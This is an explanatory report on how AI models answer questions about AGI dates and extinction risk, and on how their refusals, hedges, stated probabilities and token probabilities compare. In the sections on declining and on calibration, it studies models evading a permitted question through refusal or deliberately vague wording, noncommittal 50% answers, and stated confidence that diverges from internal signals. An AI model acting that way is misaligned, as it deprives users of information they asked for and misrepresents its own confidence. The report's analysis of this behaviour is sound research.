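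Models also misreport the forecasts they cite. Mistral Medium attributed the 2023 survey's median of 2047 to the 2022 survey, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the 2023 survey's median as 2040. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, found a more recent forecast of August 2033 for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus and repeated that year as its answer.

Human forecasters have been revising their dates every few months. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again moved the dates earlier, but only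 slightly.

The next revision was much larger. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

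All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Without web search, a model that finished training before November will answer questions about AGI just as it did before this revision. Old information explains at most part of the gap between 2027 and GPT-5.4's 2038, because GPT-5.4 was answering a question that required human-level robots. A model with the latest news could still give a date other than 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other forecasters who moved their dates after METR's report, but also many sceptics.

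When a model takes its date from experts, the date also depends on which experts it uses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that people working directly on the most advanced systems have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and uses the broader survey by Grace and colleagues to reduce selection bias. The two groups give very different dates, and a model can cite either as expert opinion.

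### How well models predict dates

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but researchers can test models on smaller advances that have already happened. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions based on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. It scored the models mainly on advances published after their training cutoffs.

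When asked for the month in which an advance would become public, all six models tended to answer too late. The median error ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. One question was about a new kind of compound that strengthened the pain relief of opioids in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that the result would come out in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025.

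The lateness is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because every advance in the study had happened by March 2026. If five of ten similar projects succeed after one year and the other five after five years, a forecaster who predicts three years for each is right on average. But a study that ends after two years will include only the five early successes, so every forecast in it will be two years too late. Even a well-calibrated model would have looked late in this test, and the results don't show how much of the lateness this effect explains.

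Wu and colleagues also included questions whose answers were unknown at the time. In one, they told the models that the best score so far on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6% as of April 2026, and asked when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Hindsight could not have influenced this question, but it is only one case. Cases where progress is faster than predicted will also come to light before cases where it is slower.

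Most of the predictions also fell on a few dates. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rule that gave the same date for every advance. They scored each answer as e^(−0.1m), where m is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer ten months off scores 0.37. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 on average, and the constant date scored 0.86. But the constant date was the average of the true dates, which no forecaster could have known in advance. For GPT-5.4, the true dates fell within roughly seven months, so a date near the middle could never be far wrong.

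In a fairer comparison, people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People scored 0.65 on dates and GPT-4o scored 0.54. The people answered after the events, so memory may have helped them even though they had to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

The models dated advances in AI more accurately than those in other sciences, with an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.29 in medicine and 0.20 in chemistry. This is somewhat encouraging for questions about AGI. However, the AI advances were single papers and benchmark results, mostly no more than a couple of years beyond the cutoff. AGI is a much larger event, and people disagree about what would count as reaching it.

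The study's evidence of overconfidence comes from a different kind of question, a yes-or-no question about whether an advance would happen by a fixed date. Some of these questions described a real advance, and others an altered version that had not happened. No model got more than 53% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models were more confident than accurate, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points. These questions are a yes-or-no version of the fixed-year format, so the result is a reason to distrust a model that is very sure AGI will, or won't, arrive by 2030. It doesn't show whether the intervals that models give around a year are too narrow.

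People have done reasonably well at longer-term forecasts about AI. Asterisk compared the experts' median dates for the 32 milestones in the earlier survey with what had happened. It judged that overall the dates were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, though deciding when AI had reached a milestone was often subjective. No language model has existed long enough to have a comparable record.

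The clustering that Wu and colleagues found also appears in the answers about AGI. Of the 50 models in Opper's open-ended poll, seven put AGI at exactly 2032, and another seven put it at 2042 or 2042.5. Five of the latter seven gave the interval 2035 to 2050 and reported its midpoint, so a date like 2042.5 is less precise than it looks.

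## When a model declines or hedges

So far, nearly every model has given an estimate, usually because the prompt required one. A model may not give one in ordinary conversation. In October 2026, the newsletter writer Julian Cribb asked ChatGPT how AI could make humans extinct, and published the reply in *How AI thinks it might end humans* (2026). The reply describes five routes to extinction. Its discussion of how likely extinction is begins "Nobody knows" and gives no figure, adding only that scientists have no reliable consensus that extinction will happen and that nobody has a sound basis for putting the risk at zero.

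The same model may give a figure in one conversation and decline to in the next. Another forum post from March 2024, *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*, reproduced part of a long exchange with Claude Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The user asked the question about superintelligence that Claude 3 Opus had answered with 30–40%, and Sonnet answered with 30–50%. The user then started a new session with the same question and could not get a guess.

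Two attempts by one user are too few to tell whether the earlier part of the first conversation made the difference or whether it was chance.

### Five kinds of reply

Replies to either question fall into five kinds.

| Kind of reply | What the model gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No estimate of any sort | "Nobody knows" (ChatGPT to Cribb) |
| Report of others' estimates | Figures or views that belong to other people | "AI researchers gave a median of 5%" (invented) |
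| Verbal probability | A word in place of a figure | "a possible future risk, not an inevitable outcome" (ChatGPT to Cribb) |
| Range | A lower and an upper figure | "perhaps around 30-50%" (Claude Sonnet, 2024) |
| Committed number | One figure, given as the model's own | 10% (Claude Opus 4.6, in a debate on Opper's tool) |

Reports, verbal probabilities and ranges are all hedges. They also occur in answers about AGI, where a model might write "not for decades", "between 2030 and 2045", or a single year.

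Replies often mix the model's own estimate with a summary of other people's views. Claude Sonnet's reply gave a range of 30–50% as "my best rough estimate", but the same sentence based it on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superintelligence would probably be disastrous, "and others in the field". The reply cited no figure from Yudkowsky or anyone else. A reader could take the range as Claude's own estimate or as its summary of what worried people think.

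Anyone who wants to average the answers has to treat each kind differently. A number the model commits to can go straight into the average. A range needs a rule, such as taking the midpoint, which would turn Claude's answer into 40%. An answer in words needs a scale that converts words to numbers. Including a report of a survey would mean counting the human respondents' answers as the model's, and a refusal provides no number to include.

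### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers publish some of the rules they want their assistants to follow. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists predictions of the future among the things an assistant may be uncertain about. By default, the assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them.

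Under this rule, ChatGPT should answer in words when a user asks whether AI will destroy humanity, but it may give a percentage if the user asks for one. Cribb's experience fits, since the article doesn't show Cribb asking for a number. A user who wants a figure should therefore ask for one before concluding that the model won't give it.

The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This works well for questions with a known answer, such as the capital of Australia, but gives little guidance on the probability of extinction. If a model answers 10%, nobody can tell whether that is a hedged right answer, which ranks above no answer, or a hedged wrong one, which ranks below it.

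Other parts of the document discourage a bare refusal, including a rule that an assistant should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, when neither has explained its reasons. OpenAI marks a reply that says only that the matter is speculation as a violation. The approved reply describes what reports suggest, offers possible reasons, and then notes that neither company has confirmed anything. By analogy, a good reply about extinction would give the published estimates and the arguments behind them before admitting that nobody knows.

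Under the Model Spec, an assistant asked for its own opinion should present its answer as subjective, but the answer needs little support. In one approved example, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers yes. The example is not about probabilities, but it shows that an answer given under pressure can follow the rules and still be arbitrary.

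Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats declining or hedging as a question of honesty. Claude should be "calibrated", conveying no more or less confidence than it has, even when it disagrees with official bodies. The constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. But it also lets Claude keep an opinion to itself, and asks for "professional reticence" about its personal views on hot-button political issues such as abortion.

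Under these rules, Claude can answer the question about extinction with a figure and honest caveats, or say openly that it would rather not give one, but it can't give a vague answer. If Claude would put the risk at 10%, "there are many perspectives on this" would be a worse answer than "I'd rather not say".

It is debatable whether the reticence rule applies to the probability of extinction. People disagree about abortion largely because their values differ, but two people with the same values can disagree about the probability of extinction because it is a forecast. Reticence seems better suited to the policy question of whether governments should halt AI development. But a model could easily treat the two questions alike, because the same people argue about both.

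The company that runs an app can also cause a refusal. Anthropic lets its business customers restrict what Claude discusses, and expects Claude to comply when a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for the restriction. The constitution's example is an airline that doesn't want its assistant to discuss the weather. A bank could likewise forbid talk of AI catastrophe, and the user might never see the instruction.

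These documents describe how two developers want their models to behave, and training doesn't always achieve that. They still help interpret a refusal, because they show that a model may withhold a number for reasons of style or policy when a differently worded request would have produced one.

### How often models decline

No published study seems to have measured how often chatbots decline when a user simply asks about extinction or AGI. The best related figure comes from Kauk's survey, but Kauk wrote the prompt to obtain numbers. Kauk told each model to reply only with a JSON object (labelled fields that a program can read), in a format with no way to decline.

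Of the 3,330 calls, 3,220 (96.7%) produced a valid answer. In 419 of these, the model put other text around the JSON object despite the instruction to write nothing else. Kauk classes 70 of the 110 failures as technical. Of the other 40 replies, 36 contained no usable JSON and four had missing or invalid values. Kauk does not count refusals separately, but if none of the technical failures were refusals, at most 40 calls (1.2%) were refused.

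A strict format makes a number likely because, once the model has written the label "probability" and a colon, almost the only text that fits next is a digit. That leaves little room for an opening such as "Nobody knows". Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also give exactly the requested format when a program will read the output, which makes a number more likely still. The 96.7% therefore shows that nearly all models will produce a number when the format requires it, but not how many would offer one in conversation, which could be far fewer.

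A model can also avoid the question while still giving a number. *OptimismBench*, which asks models for the probabilities of everyday outcomes such as passing an exam, treats an answer of exactly 50 as a refusal. These refusals made up 2% to 30% of each model's answers, despite instructions not to hedge.

Some of those 50% answers were probably real estimates, because the benchmark uses scenarios for which reasonable estimates run from 20% to 80%. The 30% is therefore better read as an upper limit on this kind of evasion. Excluding them made little difference to that study's results, since putting them back changed no model's average bias by more than 1.3 percentage points.

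On extinction, a noncommittal answer would more likely be around 10% than 50%, which would not look neutral. An answer of 10% sounds serious without sounding alarmist. Some of the 10% answers in Kauk's survey may be noncommittal in this way. If so, no filter could remove them, because they look exactly like considered estimates of 10%.

### What "unlikely" means to a model

When a model answers in words, a researcher can convert them to numbers only by knowing what number the model attaches to each word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) measured these numbers for 19 models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They asked each model ten times for a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the averages with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of how people read such words.

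The models put the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly the same as people's. They gave most other words higher numbers than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average combines people who read "possible" as close to zero with others who read it as close to 50.

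ChatGPT's phrase "possible future risk" is almost useless as an estimate. "Possible" here probably means only that nobody can rule extinction out, which is true whether the risk is one in a million or one in two.

The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. If a model uses "unlikely" for a risk of, say, 25% and its reader takes the word to mean 18%, the reader will underestimate the risk. Petridis and colleagues make this point about a medical assistant that calls side effects unlikely, and it applies equally to extinction. The shift is modest. The average numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, a total difference of about 11 points across the two words.

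This reasoning assumes that a model uses words the same way it reads them. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then, in a separate query, asked what number that phrase stood for. They measured the absolute difference between the two numbers and averaged it over 150 trials per model. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25 points.

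| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The leading models were fairly consistent, but four small ones did worse than answering 50 every time would have. Even GPT-5.5's error is large compared with the disputed estimates, such as 5% from AI researchers and 0.38% from superforecasters. The error may be smaller near zero than across the whole scale, but a phrase like "very unlikely" is still too coarse, because it could describe either estimate even though the first is about thirteen times the second.

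Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they believe to be true. Numbers for "unlikely" on its own may therefore not carry over to "human extinction is unlikely". Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more consistent between runs, but it increased the differences between models. A researcher who wants a probability should ask for one directly rather than infer it from a verbal hedge.

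### What missing answers do to an average

Refusals are harder to deal with than vague words, because they leave nothing to translate. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a researcher puts the question about extinction to one model 100 times. Forty replies are refusals, and the other sixty give figures with a mean of 12%. Let r be the mean of the figures that the model would have given in the forty missing runs. The mean of all 100 would then be

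0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × r = 7.2% + 0.4r

| Mean of the 40 hidden estimates (r) | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 8.0% |
| 12% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 27.2% |
| 100% | 47.2% |

The sixty answers fit every row equally well. Hidden low estimates could lower the mean by at most 4.8 points, because 12% is already near the bottom of the scale, but hidden high estimates could raise it by as much as 35.2 points.

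The median is safer because it stays within the range of figures the model gave. If all forty hidden estimates were lower than every visible one, the median of the 100 would lie between the tenth and eleventh lowest of the sixty visible answers. If all forty were higher, it would lie between the fiftieth and fifty-first.

Refusals could plausibly bias the mean in either direction. A model may call the question too speculative mainly when it would otherwise have given a tiny figure. Or training may have discouraged alarming answers, so that refusals replace the high figures. Refusals may also be unrelated to the figure, because the opening words of a reply can commit the model to refusing before it reaches a number, and in that case the mean stays at 12%.

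Refusals had a negligible effect on the averages in Kauk's survey. If they made up 1.2% of calls and the model would otherwise have answered 100% each time, including those answers would have raised an average of 10% by only about one point. Refusals could seriously bias a study that let models answer freely, especially one that compared models. If a new version declined whenever the old one would have given a high figure, the average of the remaining answers would fall, which would look like a lower estimate of the risk.

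A researcher could ask again in a stricter format to get the missing estimates, but the new format may change the answers. A study should at least report the number of refusals alongside the average.

### Is declining the honest answer?

Declining is defensible. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the probability of extinction, but a percentage from a chatbot can look like the result of a calculation. If the percentage mostly repeats published estimates, a user who reads 10% in the news and then gets 10% from a chatbot may count the same evidence twice. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on the risk "that does not exist among humans". Anthropic worries more generally that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's opinions more alike.

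These are good reasons to label a figure carefully, but weaker reasons to withhold it. "Nobody knows" is also true of next week's weather, and people use probabilities because they don't know. ChatGPT's reply to Cribb rules out only zero risk and certain extinction, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the danger is nearer to one in 300 or one in three.

The argument for declining also applies only to the model's own estimate. A model can report the published estimates, and how widely they differ, without endorsing any of them. Under the Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is lying by omission. ChatGPT probably didn't withhold anything deliberately, but it mentioned that experts disagree without saying how much.

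A refusal can also look suspicious because the developer has a commercial interest in the answer. Cribb had the impression that ChatGPT's replies were the kind an AI corporation would give. That is only an impression, and under the Model Spec, the assistant should criticise OpenAI when a user asks it to. But a user can't tell whether a model declined because it had no good basis for an answer or because its developer preferred a bland one.

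A model's refusal to give its own figure is easiest to defend if the model has no stable estimate. The success of Kauk's strict format doesn't show whether models have one, since a model can fill in a number field without it. Declining is also reasonable when the question is too vague to have one answer. ChatGPT's reply rightly separated extinction, the collapse of civilization and loss of human control as outcomes with "different probabilities". But it gave no probability for any of them, when it could have quoted published estimates for at least some.

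## Stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated answers compared

Suppose a model answers the question about extinction with "10%". That stated probability, the token probabilities behind it and the share of repeated runs that give each answer are all percentages, but they measure different things.

### One reply measured three ways

Take an invented case. At the point in the reply where the figure belongs, the model assigns these probabilities to the numbers that could come next:

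| Number | Token probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each number is a single token, the temperature is 1, and the model writes no reasoning first.

The stated probability, s, is the number written divided by 100, which here is 0.10. It is the only one of the three measurements that is about the future of humanity, because the number appears in a sentence about extinction. It doesn't establish whether the model has a credence, or degree of belief, of 10%.

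The token probability of "10" is P("10" | text so far) = 0.55. Software usually reports its natural logarithm, the logprob, so a researcher who sees −0.60 calculates e^(−0.60) ≈ 0.55. If the token probability rose to 0.99, the model would write "10%" more often, but the stated risk would still be 10%.

The sampled answer distribution comes from repetition. If n(a) of n replies give the answer a, then the share

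f(a) = n(a) / n

estimates the probability that the next reply will give that answer. With the settings above, the shares approach the token probabilities as n grows, so about 55 replies in 100 would say 10% and about five would say 1%.

A user who asks once sees one draw from this distribution. The answer has a one-in-ten chance of being 20% and a one-in-twenty chance of being 1%, and in either case nothing in the reply shows that the model usually gives a different answer.

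A researcher who can see the token probabilities can use them as weights and average the numbers:

m = Σ pᵢaᵢ = 0.55 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 15 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 10.05

The same weights give a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The mean is very close to the most likely answer here, but it doesn't have to be. If the model gave the last 0.10 of probability to "60" instead of "20", the mean would rise to about 14%, and the most likely answer would still be 10%.

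Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used this weighted mean as a forecast and the weighted standard deviation as a measure of its uncertainty. They used a system based on GPT-4o to forecast events in February 2024 and checked the outcomes in October. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Their system scored 0.186, and GPT-4o on its own scored 0.236.

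That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how much the token weights contributed, because the system also searched for news and trends and learned a correction from half of the forecasts before it was tested on the other 72.

### The probability of saying "Yes"

When the invented model is instead asked "Will it happen? Yes or No", it gives "Yes" a token probability of 2%. A researcher might suspect that 2% is the model's real estimate and that the 10% it stated is only its public answer.

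In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to explain what is wrong with this reading. Suppose someone has to predict each toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best strategy is to say "heads" every time, which is right on 60% of tosses. Saying "heads" only 60% of the time would be right on 52%. A model that has learned to give correct answers should therefore say "heads" with a probability near 1, even though the probability of heads is 0.6.

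The same goes for extinction. A model should answer "No" every time whether it estimated the risk at 10% or 40%, so the token probability of "Yes" would be close to zero in either case. The invented model's 2% token probability of "Yes" is therefore compatible with a stated probability of 10%, and with almost any other estimate well below 50%.

An experiment with games of chance shows how much the two kinds of probability can differ. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests with known odds, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a playing card. They gave each model each request five times in plain wording and five times in wording that asked for a fair or random result.

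GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered "heads" in every coin flip, 20 times out of 20, with an average token probability between 0.998 and 1. Both also rolled a 4 every time. When asked to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave its answer an average probability of 0.92, but the correct probability is 0.17. When asked to pick a card at random, DeepSeek-Chat always picked the seven of hearts, with an average probability of 0.994 instead of the correct 0.019.

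Neither model seemed confused about the games. They gave only possible outcomes and could state the correct odds when they explained their answers, but their token probabilities in these cases were badly wrong.

Wagner and Abend's argument about prediction doesn't fully explain this result, because a request to flip a coin has no correct answer. Even when nothing favoured one side, the probability of the word "heads" was far from the probability of a coin landing heads. There is no reason to expect the probability of the word "Yes" to match the probability of extinction any better.

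A true statement can also get a low token probability when many other words would fit, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 100%. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had a small language model continue the words "A computer is not an". The model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55%. When they adjusted for the number of plausible alternatives, the figure rose to 58%, while the figure for "A computer is an airplane" was still only 0.1%.

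A reply about extinction could likewise open with "Possibly" or "Nobody knows" instead of "Yes" or "No". Researchers often keep only the tokens that count as answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does. The invented model's 2% could come from such a calculation. If "Yes" had 1.2%, "No" had 58.8% and other openings had 40%, rescaling would give "Yes" 2%. It would also hide that four replies in ten would have opened with neither "Yes" nor "No".

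When a model simply continues text instead of answering a question, its token probabilities are biased differently, because they reflect what people write, and people tend to write about what is unusual. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Writing on AI and extinction is probably just as unrepresentative, since people who consider the risk negligible have little reason to write about it.

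Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. They accept that stated probabilities are often inaccurate, but argue that better training could make them more accurate. As a model gets better at answering yes-or-no questions, they say, the token probability of its answer will, if anything, move further from the probability of the event.

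### Practical obstacles

The weighted mean of 10.05 avoids the problem with "Yes" because it uses the token probabilities of numbers the model might state. But with real models, those probabilities are rarely as easy to read as they are in the table.

Many numbers take more than one token. Suppose the model writes one digit at a time. The token "1" could then be the start of 1, 10 or 15, so its probability is 0.05 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.70. A researcher who sees "1" at 70% doesn't know whether the model is likely to say 1% or 15%. That depends on the probabilities of the tokens that could follow, but as Toney-Wails and Wails point out, interfaces give these only for the sequence the software drew. If it drew "1", the researcher can't see what would have followed "2".

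One way round this is to make the model write a decimal and look only at the first digit after "0.". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with the formula

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

where d runs over the ten digits. The extra 0.05 places each answer in the middle of its range, so a first digit of 1 counts as 0.15.

For the invented model, the first digit is 0 with probability 0.25 (for 0.05 and 0.01), 1 with probability 0.65 (for 0.10 and 0.15) and 2 with probability 0.10. The formula gives 13.5%, although the true mean is about 10%. It overshoots because models tend to give round numbers, and 0.10 and 0.20 lie at the bottom of their ranges. It also can't return anything below 5%, so it can't reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38%. The formula was meant for measuring a model's confidence in its answers to ordinary questions,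 where the difference between 1% and 5% seldom matters, but much of the disagreement about extinction is over that difference.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) instead takes the expected value of the digit at each position. If the invented model wrote "0.10", this would give 9.3%, which is much closer. In tests on classification tasks, the method did about as well as the strongest alternative, which was to sample the stated confidence repeatedly. That makes sense, because a weighted mean of the possible numbers and an average over many replies estimate the same thing.

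Companies also restrict how much of the distribution outsiders can see. When Toney-Wails and Wails ran their experiment, OpenAI and DeepSeek showed at most the 20 most probable tokens. Suppose the visible numbers have a mean of 10.05% but account for only 98% of the probability. If the hidden 2% were all on zero, the true mean would be 9.8%, and if it were all on 100, the true mean would be 11.8%. This range is small enough for most purposes, but a researcher who wanted to know how often a model gives an extreme answer would be missing the relevant part of the distribution.

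Some companies don't show token probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated answers. Estimating the probability of a rare answer takes many repetitions. If the probability of "Yes" is 2%, ten replies will contain no "Yes" 82% of the time.

Written reasoning is the most serious obstacle, because so many current models use it. The probability that a model gives the answer a is

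P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

where r runs over all the pieces of reasoning the model might write. Suppose the invented model now reasons before it answers, and 55% of its possible reasoning ends in "so about 10%". Once it has written those words, the probability that it gives 10 as its answer is close to 1. If the reasoning had ended in "so about 5%", the probability of 5 would be close to 1 instead. Any single reply would make the model look certain, even though its answers vary just as much as before.

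The token probability in such a reply shows only how reliably the model copies its conclusion. A researcher has to run the whole process, including the reasoning, many times to recover the figures in the table. For reasoning models, repeated answers are much more informative than the token probabilities of one reply.

### How much a model's answers vary

The best evidence on repeated answers about extinction comes from the repeated runs in Kauk's survey. Kauk reports the intraclass correlation, which compares the lasting differences between models with the variation from one run to the next. If B is the variance between models (or, strictly, between combinations of a model and a reasoning setting) and W is the variance between runs of the same combination, the reliability of a single answer is

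B / (B + W)

This came to 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.62. About half of the variance in single answers therefore comes from lasting differences, and the other half appears when the same model gets the same prompt again. Averaging five answers divides the run-to-run variance by five, which raises the reliability to

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.46/5) = 0.85

The same calculation shows how much averaging narrowed the reported standard deviation of 4.6 points. For single answers, it would be about

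4.6 / √(0.54 + 0.46/5) ≈ 5.8 points

This is approximate, because the reliability covers all the reasoning settings and the 4.6 points cover only the default ones. It also implies that a typical model's repeated answers have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a difference of 4 or 5 points between two models that have each answered once is weak evidence that the models really differ.

The reliability of 0.54 is low partly because the models agree so closely. Reliability is calculated by comparing run-to-run variation with the differences between models, so it falls when those differences are small. If the models had differed as much as the AI researchers did, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the same run-to-run variation would have given a reliability of about 0.97.

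The choice of cause also varied between runs. Although rogue AI was by far the most common choice overall, all runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

High reliability doesn't make an answer accurate, since a model that had memorised "10%" would repeat it every time. Consistency can also come from the settings. Soru and Marshall set the temperature to its minimum, and the forecasts then varied by no more than 1% between runs.

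The spread of repeated answers also differs from the 90% interval that Kauk asked for. A model could write "10%, between 1% and 40%" every time, so its answers would have no spread even though its stated interval was wide.

### Which measure is better calibrated

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether a model's percentages are accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, for which zero is the best possible score. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

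In this research, confidence usually means the probability that the model's answer is correct. A p(doom) is a probability that an event will happen, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

Early results favoured token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated after pretraining alone. Models also trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature change fixed most of this.

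This fits Wagner and Abend's account that post-training concentrates probability on the best answer by rewarding the model for giving it. A higher temperature spreads the probability out again.

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and an open model on factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with half the error. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for its stated confidence and 0.078 for its answer probabilities.

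Tian and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated with how consistently they gave the same answer. Many of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the team asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. People often cite the result as evidence that stated confidence works better than token probabilities, which the team didn't have.

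Studies from 2026 have conflicting results. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found stated probabilities more accurate than token probabilities when language models predicted which of two responses, A or B, was better. Most token probabilities were above 80% or below 20%. In a group of predictions where the token probability of A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time, compared with 76% in a group where the stated probability averaged 88%. Across five such groups, the average error was 27 percentage points for token probabilities and 12 for stated ones.

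*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the reverse in six open models. The researchers showed each model a possible answer. They then either asked for a percentage, or asked whether the answer was correct and read the token probability of "true". The token-based method was better calibrated for all six models in their usual chat format. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, its error was 0.11, compared with 0.41 for percentages.

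The gap is large partly because, for each multiple-choice question, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that answers "90%" to anything plausible does very badly on such a test. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's own best guess, which was right much more often.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence in an answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. If a user asks a chatbot how sure it is of the 10% estimate it has just given, the reply may be inflated in the same way.

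*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* also reports that token-based confidence was consistently better calibrated in preliminary tests. However, its scoring counted any reply without both a valid answer and a valid percentage as a wrong answer given with full confidence. Formatting mistakes alone can therefore make stated confidence look worse.

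Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer the best explanation of why studies disagree. They kept five open models' existing answers and stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

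The answers were the same throughout, but the choice of preceding text changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and test. Where researchers measure the token probability can therefore determine which measure looks better calibrated. Likewise, the invented model's probability of 0.55 for "10" applies to one prompt, and the model could give "10" a very different probability after another prompt.

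Choosing the most capable model doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but reports its confidence correctly.

The two kinds of confidence may also have different sources inside a model. As a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat that list as a point in a space and look for directions that track particular properties. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction that tracks whether the model's answer is correct and another that tracks the confidence it states. Their similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means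 unrelated. A model can therefore have good information about its own accuracy and still state a percentage that doesn't reflect it.

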